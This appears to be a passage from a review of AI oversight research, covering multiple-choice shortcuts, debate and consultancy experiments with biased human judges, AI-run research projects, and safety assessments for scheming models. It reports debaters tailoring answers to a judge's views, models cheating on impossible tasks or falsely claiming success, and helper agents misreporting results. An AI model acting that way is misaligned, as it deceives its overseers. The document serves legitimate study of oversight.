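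Chandak and colleagues tested how common such clues are by training a small language model to pick answers from the options without seeing the question. It scored 39% on MMLU, where chance is 25%, and 41% on MMLU-Pro, where chance is 10%. On SuperGPQA, which language models helped to write, it scored 34%, where chance is also 10%. GPQA was designed with explicit measures against such clues, so the SuperGPQA result doesn't show that GPQA has the same weakness. The model was trained on many sets of options with known answers. Without this training it scored only 23% on MMLU-Pro, and a human judge who is new to the questions may notice even fewer clues.

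A high score from the options alone doesn't always mean that the options are faulty. In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025) gave 12 models only the options from ARC (a set of school science questions), MMLU and SuperGPQA. All of them beat chance, and GPT-5 reached 56% on ARC. In the samples of written reasoning that the researchers read, models sometimes relied on shallow clues, such as choosing 1.5 because it was the "messiest" number, but more often they recalled facts, ruled out false statements or worked out what the missing question must have been. When a model tried to guess the question and then answered correctly, its guess matched the real question 83% of the time on ARC and 77% on MMLU, compared with 9% and 13% when it answered wrongly. Written reasoning may not reflect how a model reached its answer, and the researchers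 treat it only as soft evidence.

Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues (2026), in *BenchMarker*, test for this distinction by flagging a question only if models can answer it from the options alone but guess incorrectly what the question was. They also found that adding wrong options to reduce guesswork can introduce flaws. The options that a language model added to MMLU-Pro lowered scores, but some were implausible and others were correct answers marked wrong in the key.

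In an oversight experiment, clues in the answer options also help unaided judges, so using their accuracy on the same options as a baseline removes much of the distortion. This baseline doesn't correct for judges who accept bad reasoning during the debate, because the unaided judges never hear that reasoning.

### Taking the options away

Chandak and colleagues propose to stop showing the options. The model answers in its own words, and a second model compares the answer with the recorded one, which the researchers call answer matching. They tested how well different grading methods agreed with reliable grades, using a measure called Scott's π:

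π = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

π is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. For the judge who understands 40% of two-option debates, observed agreement is 0.7 and chance agreement is 0.5, so π is 0.4.

On hard problems from MATH, a set of competition mathematics questions, ordinary multiple-choice grading reached a π of only 0.26, mostly because it gave credit to models that couldn't solve the problem without seeing the options. Having the model judge each option separately raised π to 0.43, and answer matching reached 0.97 even when a very small model compared the answers.

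Two researchers checked which of the 198 GPQA Diamond questions still make sense without answer options and have a single answer, and found 126. On those questions, removing the options lowered models' scores by more than 20%, and the best model tested then scored 60%. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so the drop is more informative than the 60% score.

Answer matching measures what a model knows better, but it requires the right answer, which a person supervising a superhuman system wouldn't have. On MATH, DeepSeek V3 reached a π of 0.98 when it could see the recorded answer and 0.72 when it had to judge correctness without it. On GPQA Diamond and MMLU-Pro, more than 80% of the mistakes strong models made without the recorded answer were cases where they accepted a wrong answer.

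Researchers could still make an oversight experiment more realistic by using questions without options. If a judge sees a single proposed answer and must accept or reject it, the judge can't assume that one of the options is right. Chandak and colleagues point out that anyone who can verify single answers can also choose from a list, but not the other way round. A coin flip would still be right half the time. If the judge instead has to write an answer after talking to an AI system, guessing almost never works, but the judge can copy the system's answer. In both versions the label records only whether the final answer is correct, so a judge who believed the false claim about entropy would still get full marks.

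### Asking for the error itself

Recchia and colleagues built datasets in which a model has to judge whether a solution is sound and, if it thinks the solution is flawed, identify the error. Each solution is labelled as sound or flawed, and most flawed solutions also come with an expert's description of the error. These descriptions make it possible to check whether a model that correctly judged a solution to be flawed also found the actual error.

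| Dataset | Field | Who produced the solutions | What counts as finding the error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Adversarial MedQA | Medicine | A language model, on exam questions selected because they were hard for it | Describing the same problem as the clinician |
| GPQA Diamond Plus | Science | Experts wrote the flawed solutions, and each question also has a sound one | Finding the first error |
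| Modified TheoremQA | Mathematics | Language models wrote both sound and flawed solutions | Finding the first error |
| Python650 | Programming | Language models argued for and against the correctness of programs | Describing the same fault in the argument as the expert |
| CELS | Law, surgery and Lojban (an invented language) | Language models, with experts marking every sentence | Describing the same fault in a sentence as the expert |

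GPQA Diamond Plus has 382 solutions that experts considered reliable enough to use, half of them sound and half flawed. A Claude Sonnet model decided whether each description of an error matched the expert's. Recchia and colleagues acknowledge that the model may favour some styles of explanation over others.

The next table gives the best result on each task and a comparison score. The verdict score is the F1 score for sound solutions. The error score is the share of flawed solutions, or flawed sentences in CELS, for which the model found the expert's error.

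| Dataset | Verdict: best model | Verdict: comparison | Error: best model | Error: comparison |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Adversarial MedQA | 0.94 | 0.55 | 80% | 34% |
| GPQA Diamond Plus | 0.80 | None | 69% | 79% |
| Modified TheoremQA | 0.87 | None | 87% | 91% |
| Python650, arguments about programs | 0.97 | 0.89 | 77% | 60% |
| CELS, law | 0.90 | 0.91 | 82% | 59% |
| CELS, Lojban | 0.90 | 0.92 | 87% | 87% |
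| CELS, surgery | 0.94 | 0.94 | 82% | 85% |

Most of the comparison scores come from human experts. The medical score comes from a single clinician, but several clinicians helped to set the labels, so that score probably understates what a group could do. Recchia and colleagues had no human score for science and mathematics, so they instead gave OpenAI's o3 both the sound and the flawed solution and asked it to name the first error. On science, o3 agreed with the expert author only 79% of the time. Some of the disagreement probably comes from ambiguity about where an argument first goes wrong, so the best model's 69% looks better against 79% than against 100%.

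The verdict score for science is also less impressive than it looks, because half the solutions are sound and a model that approved every solution would get an F1 of 0.67.

### Whether good verdicts came from finding the errors

Claude Opus 4, o3-mini and GPT-4o had similar verdict scores on GPQA Diamond Plus, but GPT-4o was clearly worse at identifying the errors. Recchia and colleagues conclude that detecting that something is wrong and explaining what is wrong are distinct abilities.

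They may well be, but comparing the two scores doesn't prove it, because the verdict score covers all solutions and the error score only the flawed ones. Suppose, with invented figures, that a judge gives the right verdict on 70% of the solutions and finds 40% of the errors. Either of these judges would get those scores on 100 sound and 100 flawed solutions:

- **The lenient judge** approves all 100 sound solutions. It rejects 40 of the flawed ones and names the right error every time. It is right in 140 cases out of 200, or 70%.
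- **The suspicious judge** approves 70 sound solutions and rejects 70 flawed ones, but it names the right error in only 40 of those 70 rejections. It is also right 70% of the time.

The lenient judge misses many errors but always has a good reason for rejecting a solution. The suspicious judge rejects 30 flawed solutions for a wrong reason, which is the hidden failure that error labels are supposed to reveal. To distinguish the two judges, researchers should report the share of correct rejections that name the real error, which would be 100% for the lenient judge and 57% for the suspicious one.

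Python650 provides more direct evidence. Recchia and colleagues selected 294 arguments that reached the right conclusion about a program but didn't correctly identify what was wrong with the program. The best model described the fault in 40% of these arguments, compared with 77% of the wider set of flawed arguments. For human experts, the figures were 26% and 60%. Both models and people often missed subtle errors when they agreed with the conclusion. The human score may also be low because experts disagree about what the main fault is, so the 40% may not be a precise measure of the model's skill.

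On a closed-form question, a judge who accepts a flawed argument for the correct answer still gets the verdict right. An experiment that scores only verdicts would count this as a success, and developers who trained a model on those verdicts would reward it for faulty reasoning.

Recchia and colleagues tested models working alone, so their results don't show whether debate or any other protocol helps a judge find errors, though the datasets could be used to test this. They suggest using the datasets if debate becomes less accurate on harder questions. That could happen because judges find the debates more difficult, or because debaters on both sides turn to misleading arguments when telling the truth no longer gives them much of an advantage. The second would be more worrying, since training would then encourage dishonesty. The verdicts would look the same in either case, but a researcher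 with error labels can check whether the debaters are pointing to real flaws.

### How close this comes to real review

Asking a judge to find the error makes guessing much less effective. Suppose a flawed solution has ten steps, and a judge understands 40% of such solutions and picks a step at random in the rest. The judge finds 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 46% of the errors, so guessing adds 6 points, compared with 30 for two-option verdicts. Clues in the options become less useful too, because noticing that one answer has no unit isn't enough to describe a fault in the derivation. Finding the error also resembles a supervisor's review of a report or program, where knowing only that something is wrong doesn't much help whoever has to fix it.

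Requiring a judge to find the error may ask for more than supervision needs. An experienced reviewer can be right to distrust an argument without being able to locate the mistake, and prover-estimator debate was designed so that the honest side doesn't have to locate it. A reliable verdict could be enough to train a model. The main reason to want the error as well is that it helps predict the judge's verdicts in other cases. A judge who rejected a solution because of its real flaw will probably reject the next solution with that flaw, while a judge who disliked its tone may not.

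The labels still depend on an expert who has already found the flaw, so the datasets can't include an obfuscated argument whose mistake nobody can locate, or a solution that goes wrong in a way the field doesn't yet understand. They also penalise a judge who finds a real error the expert overlooked. This is a small problem while judges are weaker than the experts, but o3 and Claude Opus 4 already beat the human comparison scores on several of the tasks.

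Many of the flaws are artificial too. Experts deliberately wrote the ones in GPQA Diamond Plus, and researchers asked models to introduce those in some of the other sets. Recchia and colleagues acknowledge that a deceptive model, or one trained to win debates, might make different kinds of errors. An expert who plants an error knows somebody is supposed to find it, and usually makes it serious enough to change the final answer. A strong judge can then solve the problem independently, see that the answers differ and reject the solution without reading most of it. The medical set is better in this respect because its errors are the model's own mistakes, though they weren't attempts to hide anything.

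Errors are also far more common in these datasets than they may be in practice. A judge might object to 80% of flawed solutions and 20% of sound ones. If half the solutions are flawed, as on GPQA Diamond Plus, four out of five objections are justified. If only one solution in 50 is flawed, fewer than 8% are justified, and a busy supervisor might start to ignore the objections. Researchers could easily test the effect of rarer errors by mixing the flawed solutions with many more sound ones. Serious errors that a capable model made by itself and that experts discovered only later would be harder to collect, but closer to the errors a supervisor has to catch.

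## Judges who already hold a belief about the answer

Few people have an opinion about which mitochondrial protein is least likely to be affected by a mutation inherited from the father, and few outside the field care which answer is right. This makes such questions convenient for research, because an unaided judge scores near chance and most of any improvement must therefore come from the protocol. But supervisors of real AI systems will often already have a view. For example, a health official who has promoted a drug for years may one day have to judge an AI system's report that the drug doesn't work.

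If a judge already holds a belief about the answer, the system can win easily by arguing for it. The judge can also fail in two ways, by keeping a wrong answer or by giving up a right one. Accuracy combines the two, so a protocol that corrects ten judges and misleads ten others appears to have no effect. Researchers can separate the two failures only by recording each judge's answer before and after the debate.

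### Claims about COVID-19

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, studied judges who already held beliefs about COVID-19, using 121 true-or-false claims. They surveyed 650 people in the United States and selected 68 as judges. Half had mainstream views, and the other half were sceptics who thought that the virus was man-made and that vaccines and masks were ineffective. The claims came from a fact-checking dataset with labels based on journal articles. One claim was that homemade cloth masks block aerosols less well than surgical masks. A firm believer in masks might reject this claim because it sounds like a criticism of masks.

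GPT-4o played the debaters and the consultant. It could cite both reliable and misleading sources, which the judges couldn't read. The judges gave an answer, questioned the AI systems over three rounds, and answered again. The consultant argued for the right answer half the time. Each protocol had 448 sessions, and the table shows the judges' accuracy before and after the questioning.

| Sessions | Mainstream judges | Sceptical judges |
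| --- | --- | --- |
| Debate | 64.2% → 71.1% | 62.0% → 69.0% |
| Consultancy, all sessions | 63.4% → 56.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |
| Consultant agreed with the judge's first answer | 61.3% → 59.5% | 58.8% → 63.2% |
| Consultant disagreed with it | 65.5% → 52.6% | 59.8% → 65.4% |

Judges were 10 points more accurate after debate than after consultancy. The difference was 15 points for mainstream judges and 5 points for sceptics, though the 5-point difference is not statistically significant. Debate raised accuracy by about seven points in both groups. Its advantage over consultancy was larger for mainstream judges only because consultancy made them less accurate.

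The steepest fall, from 65.5% to 52.6%, happened when the consultant disagreed with mainstream judges. Rahman and colleagues write that disagreement frequently triggers resistance, but their figures for these 116 sessions suggest the opposite:

- In 76 sessions the judge was right at first, so the consultant was arguing for a falsehood. The judge gave up the right answer in 46 of them.
- In the other 40 the judge was wrong and the consultant was right. The judge accepted the correction in 31 of them.

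The judges adopted the consultant's answer in 77 of the 116 sessions, or about two thirds. Their initial answers had been right about two thirds of the time, so a consultant who contradicted them was usually wrong. A judge who always gave way would have been right 34.5% of the time. These judges did badly because they were too easily persuaded. Sceptics who started with the right answer were more likely to keep it, and gave it up in 25 of 64 sessions.

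A consultant who agreed with the judge did a different kind of harm. When mainstream judges started with a wrong answer and the consultant supported it, the judges kept it in 39 of 43 sessions. They had little reason to change it, since nobody presented the other side.

Debate also gave judges a better sense of when they were right. Rahman and colleagues measured this with the Brier score, the average squared difference between a judge's stated confidence and the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong). Lower scores are better, and a judge who always claimed 50% confidence would score 0.25. The score improved from 0.272 to 0.231 with debate and worsened from 0.266 to 0.335 with consultancy.

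The comparison between debate and consultancy is weaker than you would expect from the number of sessions. All 68 people judged consultancies first, and the researchers then picked 51 of these judges for the debates, favouring those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. Some of debate's advantage may therefore come from better and more practised judges.

The sceptics' first answers were also only two to four points less accurate than those of the mainstream judges. Their general views evidently had little bearing on most of the claims. The study is therefore better evidence about people with strong opinions on a subject than about people whose opinions lead them to the wrong answer.

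### Beliefs that favour the wrong answer

Carro and colleagues tested both human and model judges, using Claude Opus 4.5 as the debater. They wrote their questions so that a mistaken general belief would make a particular wrong answer attractive. For example, someone who thinks nobody has ever built a reliable supersonic aircraft will find it plausible that the United States only funded exploratory research into supersonic passenger flight in the 1970s. In fact it banned such flights, which would have been pointless if the aircraft didn't exist. The researchers wrote ten questions on each of ten topics. Before the debates, people's answers to the specific questions matched their general beliefs 67% of the time.

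Each participant judged one case. In the main debate condition, the accuracy of 92 people rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. In consultancy, the accuracy of 80 people went from 51.3% to 48.8%, while their average confidence rose from 57% to 73%.

The final score of 57.6% isn't far above chance, and people who started at 41.3% would have made about half of that improvement by ignoring their beliefs and guessing. But guessing would also have turned many right answers into wrong ones. Only 4 of the 38 people who started with the right answer abandoned it, while 19 of the 54 who started with a wrong answer switched to the right one. This is good evidence that the arguments themselves helped.

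After reading a debate in which one side defended the truth, the 45 people with a mistaken general belief improved from 20.0% to 44.4% correct, so most of them were still wrong. The 47 with a correct belief improved from 61.7% to 70.2%. Neither change is significant by itself.

It's unclear whether debate also changed the judges' general beliefs. Carro and colleagues had another 89 people read a debate and then answer a different question on the same topic. They scored 58.4%, which the researchers take as a sign that the benefit carries over, but the score is not statistically distinguishable from chance. A supervisor may accept a correction on one point but keep the belief that caused the mistake, and that belief would then cause other mistakes.

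Using several judges only partly solves this problem. Carro and colleagues took the verdicts of people who had read the same debate, grouped them into threes after the fact, and took each group's majority vote. The majority was right 43.1% of the time before the debate and 62.5% after it. In groups where most members held the mistaken belief, however, the majority was right only 41.7% of the time even after the debate. A panel therefore can't be relied on to correct an error that most of its members share, though it can make up for one member's mistake. This matters for oversight because the people who supervise an AI system may well have the same training and employer.

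The beliefs in this study were also weak. The researchers deliberately chose topics that most people don't know much about, and participants rated their confidence at 58 out of 100 on average before the debate. People have no reason to resist learning that Concorde existed, for example. COVID-19 is closer to a subject on which people take sides, but the judges in that study answered anonymously and lost nothing by changing their minds. An official who has to admit a mistake in public may be much harder to correct, and neither study tested that.

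Oversight researchers could borrow the method for science questions. Many people have mistaken ideas about physics, for instance that heavy objects fall faster than light ones in a vacuum. If researchers first recorded the judges' ideas and then chose questions the judges would get wrong because of them, they could test whether judges correct a mistaken belief and still have reliable labels.

### Persuasion that needs no prior belief

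People can also be biased on a subject they have never thought about. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) used AI-written debates about four detective stories. In each debate, one side accused the culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. The researchers rewrote the arguments of the right side in some debates and the wrong side in others, using styles that exploit known biases in human judgement but keeping the facts of the story the same. Each of the 369 participants read one debate, but not the story, and chose a suspect.

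Judges chose the first speaker's suspect 66.9% of the time when the first speaker used a manipulative style, and 49.7% when the second speaker did. Half of that difference, 8.6 points, is the average shift towards the manipulative speaker (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). In debates without manipulation, however, judges chose the first speaker's suspect 70.8% of the time, so the manipulation seems to have helped only second speakers. This may be chance, because only 72 people judged the debates without manipulation.

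The experiment also prevented the opponent from objecting to misleading passages, although those objections are supposed to protect the judge in a debate. Liu and colleagues rewrote one side's speeches but kept the other side's unchanged, so the opponent was still answering the original text. The result shows that style can sway judges when nobody points it out. A live opponent might have reduced the effect or copied the style.

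The most confident judges, who rated their confidence at 6 or 7 on a seven-point scale, were right less than half the time, though judges as a whole were right only about 52% of the time. Accuracy hardly varied with confidence, so a researcher couldn't have used confidence to pick out the correct verdicts. Confidence was more useful in Carro and colleagues' experiments, where keeping only the verdicts with a confidence of at least 75 out of 100 raised accuracy from 61% to 74%. The difference may come from the deliberate manipulation, or from the stories, whose evidence supports more than one reading. A developer who plans to discard unsure verdicts would have to check that confidence predicts accuracy on the task in question.

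Noticing the manipulation did not help much either. Only 30% of the judges who read a manipulated debate correctly identified the side that used it. These judges chose that side less often than the other judges did (48% against 63%), but they were no more accurate. This is to be expected when the side using manipulation is right as often as it is wrong, because a judge who distrusts a slick argument will reject some true conclusions along with the false ones.

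Liu and colleagues also report that judges were right 63% of the time when the truthful side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. But the speaking order was the same in every version of a given story, so the two stories in which the truthful side spoke first may have been easier.

None of these effects depends on what the judge believed beforehand, so closed-form science questions are no worse than detective stories for studying them. Liu and colleagues name scientific judgement as an important next case. An experimenter could make the same changes to debates on GPQA and measure the effect on the verdicts.

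### Models as stand-ins for people with beliefs

Judges with particular beliefs are expensive to find. Rahman et al. and Carro et al. both tried asking a language model to play them instead.

Rahman and colleagues gave GPT-4o the age, politics, background and COVID-19 opinions of their real participants. After debates written with the judge's profile in mind, these model judges were right 78.5% of the time, compared with 70.1% for the people and 69.8% for GPT-4o without a profile. The researchers regard this as promising for supervision, and it may be, if the aim is accurate verdicts. But a model that stands in for people in a study of bias has to make the same mistakes as they do. With a profile, GPT-4o gave the same verdict as the person it imitated in 66.1% of debates, and without one in 67.9%. Even if their errors had nothing to do with each other, judges with accuracies of 70.1% and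 78.5% would agree about 61% of the time:

0.701 × 0.785 + 0.299 × 0.215 ≈ 0.61

The profile therefore made the model more accurate, but no more like the person.

Carro and colleagues instructed models to hold either the correct or the mistaken general belief on each topic. The next table shows how judges with the mistaken belief did.

| Judge | Accuracy before debate | Accuracy after debate |
| --- | --- | --- |
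| People | 20.0% | 44.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3.5% | 20.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 13.1% | 8.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 16.7% | 5.6% |

Debate appeared to correct mistaken beliefs with Gemini but to strengthen them with GPT-5.2, so a team that used only one of these models would have reached a conclusion that depended on which one it chose.

Part of the explanation may be that an assigned belief isn't much like a real one. The people in the study didn't know the facts, but Claude Sonnet 4 knew most of them, answering 85% of the questions correctly without an assigned belief. The models also had instructions to answer from the assigned point of view but to change their minds if the debate gave strong enough reasons. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that the verdicts may partly reflect how each model handled those conflicting instructions.

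Models may still be useful for preparing experiments with people. Liu and colleagues first tested their manipulated debates on six models. They kept a debate only if at least one model changed its verdict in favour of the manipulated side and none changed it the other way. On average, the debates they kept also moved people towards the manipulated side. However, no participants saw the rejected debates, so it's unclear whether the models' verdicts predicted how people would respond. The researchers had planned to compare human and model judges directly and collected the data, but left the comparison out of the paper.

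### Disputed facts and questions of value

All three studies count right and wrong verdicts, so they need questions with a known answer. Many people disagree about whether masks reduce infections, but evidence can settle the question. Whether a city should require masks on buses also depends on how much inconvenience people should accept to prevent an illness. Two people can agree on all the facts and still give different answers, and no label could show that either has made an error. If a debate changes someone's mind about the rule, an observer can't tell from the change alone whether they have thought more carefully or been swayed by clever rhetoric.

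Carro and colleagues avoided value questions because the subjects on which people hold the strongest beliefs, such as divisive political ones, often have no agreed truth. The only debate experiment on subjective questions they know of is their own earlier study, which had no human judges. By their account, nobody has yet tested whether debate helps people judge questions of value. They plan a separate study of such questions, with measures such as bias and fairness.

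*AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) had four models debate 145 moral dilemmas and contested questions before a weaker model acting as judge. The researchers first found out which answer each debater normally gave. They then described the judge to the debater as someone likely to hold the opposite view, and let the debater choose a side. The judge itself was instructed to be objective. The debaters tended to choose the side that suited the judge described to them, although they were more persuasive when they defended their own usual answer.

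One would fear this behaviour in a system whose supervisor has known opinions. When the supervisor is wrong about a question of fact, one can detect the behaviour by checking the system's answer against the label. Questions of value have no label, and a flattering answer may look just like good advice.

One reply is that many value-laden decisions rest on factual sub-questions, which researchers can test. Suppose, with invented figures, that two city councillors disagree about requiring masks on buses. One would support the rule if it prevented at least 20 hospital admissions a year, and the other only if it prevented at least 100. Both should vote against the rule if the true figure is below 20 and for it if the figure is 100 or more, so their values matter only in between. A protocol that helped them estimate the figure accurately could therefore settle much of the dispute without anyone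 deciding whose values are better. Rahman and colleagues' results partly support this, since debate made both mainstream and sceptical judges more accurate on factual claims of this kind.

The reply works less well when somebody has to decide which sub-questions to ask. An AI adviser could answer every question about hospital admissions correctly and never mention deaf passengers who rely on lip-reading. A councillor who had never thought about them wouldn't notice the omission. Dishonest debaters in OpenAI's physics debates used true statements in a similar way.

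Researchers could still score some value-laden decisions by each judge's own standard. They would ask the councillors for their thresholds, hold a debate about the number of admissions, and then ask for a vote. If the true figure is 50 and the first councillor votes against the rule, that councillor has made a mistake, whatever one thinks of the threshold. This method requires people to know their thresholds in advance. It also treats any change of values during the debate as an error, although some people will have good reasons for changing their minds.

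## Judging AI-run research and safety assessments

Judges in oversight experiments usually settle one question at a time, but people who supervise AI systems increasingly have to assess whole research projects. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) cites Anthropic's report that its model Claude "led" 26% of the company's research and development work in August 2026. Claude counts as leading a task if it does most of the work in response to a general request while a person supervises, corrects and approves that work. Without a list of options to choose from, that person has to decide whether the experiments were worth running and whether the results support the conclusions.

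### Two research projects run by AI agents

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave an AI agent the central questions of two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agent (a model that can run programs and use the web by itself) didn't see the papers, and it couldn't look up the answers because they hadn't been published. The researchers who wrote each paper had already spent months on its question, and they reviewed the agent's work as they would a conference submission.

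One question was whether people can measure and control a language model's personality traits by changing its internal weights. The other was how to build an alarm for models that make predictions from tables of data, such as hospital records. These models become less accurate when new data differ from the examples they rely on, and nobody notices because the correct answers arrive late or never. The alarm had to go off only when accuracy actually fell.

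The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, and additional money for computing. They did nearly all the engineering without help, including repairs to rented machines that kept crashing, and ran hundreds of experiments. But they gave up their more ambitious ideas after small tests. The agent working on personality had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. The other rejected six approaches in its first 14 hours, then wrote a paper arguing that the desired kind of alarm could not exist.

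On a scale from 1 to 6, the authors gave the personality paper a 2 and the alarm paper a 1, both clear rejections. They found both papers hard to follow and also had more basic objections:

- The agent had picked its personality traits by hand. It trained the model on text typical of a trait and then measured the trait mainly by counting typical words, so a mere change of vocabulary could look like control over personality.
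- The failure of a few approaches doesn't show that every approach must fail. The alarm that the agent recommended instead repeated methods other researchers had already published.

The reviewer of the alarm paper, Viet Nguyen, added that in his experience the signals the agent tried do fail. If asked a closed-form question about whether those signals work, the agent would have answered correctly. But it drew the wrong conclusions from the failures and added too little to earlier work.

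The agents also received reviews from AI systems. In about fifteen rounds, an AI reviewer that saw only the finished paper never recommended acceptance. It raised many of the experts' objections, including the one about hand-picked traits, but listed them among a lot of minor ones. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats when they should have redesigned the experiments. Finding the faults was evidently easier than working out which were fatal. Because neither paper deserved acceptance, Kirgis and colleagues can't tell whether the AI reviewer recognised poor work or would have rejected any paper.

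This is early evidence about what agents can do, since it covers only two papers. The reviewers knew that an AI system had written the papers, and may have preferred their own approaches. Some of the lead researchers are also known for doubting that AI systems will soon improve themselves without limit, as they acknowledge. When the researchers repeated the alarm project with GPT-5.6 Sol, they saw most of the same faults, but developers have since released stronger models.

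The study is also limited as evidence about oversight because the papers were bad enough for the reviewers to reject them with confidence scores of 4 and 5 out of 5. We can't tell from this whether the same experts would catch a subtle error in a persuasive paper.

### Code that passes its tests

In software, researchers can compare a closed-form label directly with an expert's decision, because much code comes with automatic tests. SWE-bench is a set of real problems from open-source projects. It counts a model's change to the code as a success if the change passes the tests. For METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers, the people who decide which changes a project adopts, reviewed 296 AI-written changes and decided whether they would accept them. (A PR, or pull request, is a proposed change.)

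The maintainers also reviewed human-written changes that the projects had already adopted, though METR didn't tell them which these were. They accepted only 68%. METR therefore divided the acceptance rate for AI changes by the rate for human ones, so a model with 34% of its changes accepted would score 50%. Even after this adjustment, success rates were about 24 percentage points lower when judged by the maintainers than when judged by the tests. The gap was 18 points for the scikit-learn project and 43 for pytest.

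METR also estimated how long a task can be, in human working time, before a model's success rate falls to half. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the estimate was about 50 minutes when success was judged by the tests and 8 minutes when it was judged by the maintainers' decisions. These figures are imprecise because SWE-bench covers too narrow a range of task lengths, and the models date from 2024 and 2025. METR is confident that the tests greatly overstate the length, but not that the gap is growing.

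Tests can also be too strict. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise*, developers write the tests in a pull request to check one specific change, so a different but correct solution may fail them.

If an oversight experiment used such tests as its answer key, a judge who predicted every test result would get a perfect score but would approve many changes that the maintainers would reject. The maintainers' decisions aren't a perfect standard either, since they rejected nearly a third of the changes that their projects had adopted.

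### Crisp tasks, fuzzy tasks and safety assessments

*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, classifies research tasks by how well people can evaluate the results. Geoffrey Irving co-wrote both this paper and the original proposal for debate.

A crisp task, such as proving a theorem, has clear criteria for success, and experts reliably agree when they judge it. Fuzzy tasks, which Cotra had asked for in 2021, lack such criteria, but Bowkis and colleagues add that some are easy to supervise. People can recognise a bus in a picture, for instance, even though they would struggle to specify exactly what makes it one. Bowkis and colleagues worry about hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks, on which human judgement is systematically flawed.

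How hard a task is to supervise also depends on the judge:

| | Easy for the judge | Hard for the judge |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Crisp | A simple sum, for most adults | A GPQA question, for someone who knows no science |
| Fuzzy | Whether a picture shows a bus | Whether an experiment reveals if a model is honest |

GPQA therefore reproduces the judge's difficulty but not the fuzziness.

The most important fuzzy task in the argument is what Bowkis and colleagues call an overall safety assessment, an estimate of the probability that a new AI system is not scheming (pursuing a hidden aim). They imagine developers using each generation of AI agents to help assess the next, and deploying the new system if the assessment shows a low risk. An overly optimistic estimate could lead them to use a dangerous system, including for safety research.

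Researchers can't safely check such an estimate by giving the system a chance to do serious harm, so they have to rely on indirect evidence. This includes honesty tests, measurements of a model's internal activity, and experiments on "model organisms", which are models deliberately given a fault so that researchers can study it. Someone must then judge how much each result reveals about the new system. Charlie Griffin (2026), in *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, calls such tasks "unsafe to verify". He thinks the lack of safe feedback may make safety research harder to automate than research that makes models more capable, where a developer can measure whether the new model does better.

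### Why errors might survive review

Bowkis and colleagues set aside the possibility that agents deliberately sabotage the research. They still expect serious errors to survive review and to be harder to find than errors in human research.

One reason is that if developers train agents by rewarding work that reviewers approve, the remaining errors will tend to be ones reviewers don't notice, as in Wen and colleagues' experiments with RLHF. Agents may also make mistakes that no reviewer would think to look for. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py", which would reveal the test's purpose to the model taking it. Reviewers would also have far more material to get through, and some arguments might use concepts that people can't follow. Finally, agents with the same weights and training data may repeat the same mistake across many papers.

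Human scientists also make errors of judgement that last for decades. In the 19th century, physicists widely accepted that light travelled through a medium called the aether, and abandoned the idea only after the Michelson–Morley experiment and Einstein's theory of special relativity. In most fields later work eventually corrects such errors, but the correction to a safety assessment may come only after the developer has deployed the system.

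Joe Carlsmith (2025), in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, is more optimistic about part of this work. He thinks much alignment research looks like normal science, which people have a fairly good record of evaluating. Kirgis and colleagues' results partly support this view, because both projects were empirical AI research and the experts had no trouble judging them. Carlsmith also thinks some forms of alignment research might be especially difficult to evaluate, and an overall safety assessment is probably one of them.

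There is little direct evidence on whether AI research contains more hidden errors than human research. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' own tests, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45% of impossible programming tasks and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed success in 29% of cases. But the testers knew the tasks were impossible, so the deception was easy to spot. Kirgis and colleagues looked for similar behaviour in their agents' records and found nothing significant. The agents dropped attractive claims when the results didn't support them. Helper agents made up or misreported results five times, and the main agent caught every case. Agents can also make some checks easier, for example by supplying a program that reproduces all the results in a paper.

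Bowkis and colleagues suggest a more direct test, in which one team instructs an agent to hide errors in a collection of research papers and another team looks for the errors with AI help. Researchers could also plant the same number of errors in human-written papers and compare the two sets.

### A hundred steps and ten reports

A long project leaves less room for error than an exam. Suppose a judge has to assess 100 steps and gets each one right with a probability of 95%, and that the mistakes are independent. The probability of getting through the project without a mistake is

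0.95^100 ≈ 0.006

or 0.6%. The judge will make five mistakes on average. On an exam, five wrong answers out of 100 would be an excellent result, because they don't affect the other 95. But if every step of the project matters, a single mistake can ruin the conclusion. For even a 50% chance of making none, the judge would have to be right 99.3% of the time.

In many projects most mistakes do little harm. If only one mistake in 20 affected the conclusion, the judge would have a 78% chance of avoiding a harmful one. Mistakes may also share a cause. Suppose the judge has a 5% chance of misunderstanding the whole method and getting every step wrong, and otherwise gets every step right. The judge is still right on 95% of steps on average, but the chance of a faultless review rises from 0.6% to 95%.

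Common causes therefore make a faultless review more likely in this example. But when a judge combines several pieces of evidence, common causes make the conclusion less reliable than it looks. Suppose a judge starts with even odds that a new system is safe and then reads ten favourable reports, each twice as likely to appear if the system is safe as if it isn't. If the reports are independent, each one doubles the odds, so the final odds are 1,024 to 1, or a 99.9% probability that the system is safe. But if all ten rest on one shared assumption and together are worth no more than a single report, the odds are only 2 to 1, or 67%.

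| Number of separate assumptions behind the ten reports | Odds of safety | Probability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 1,024 to 1 | 99.9% |
| 5 | 32 to 1 | 97% |
| 2 | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| 1 | 2 to 1 | 67% |

Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that all assume the persona selection model, a theory of how AI agents behave. Even if the papers contained no other error, a reviewer who checked every calculation in all ten could still end up far too confident.

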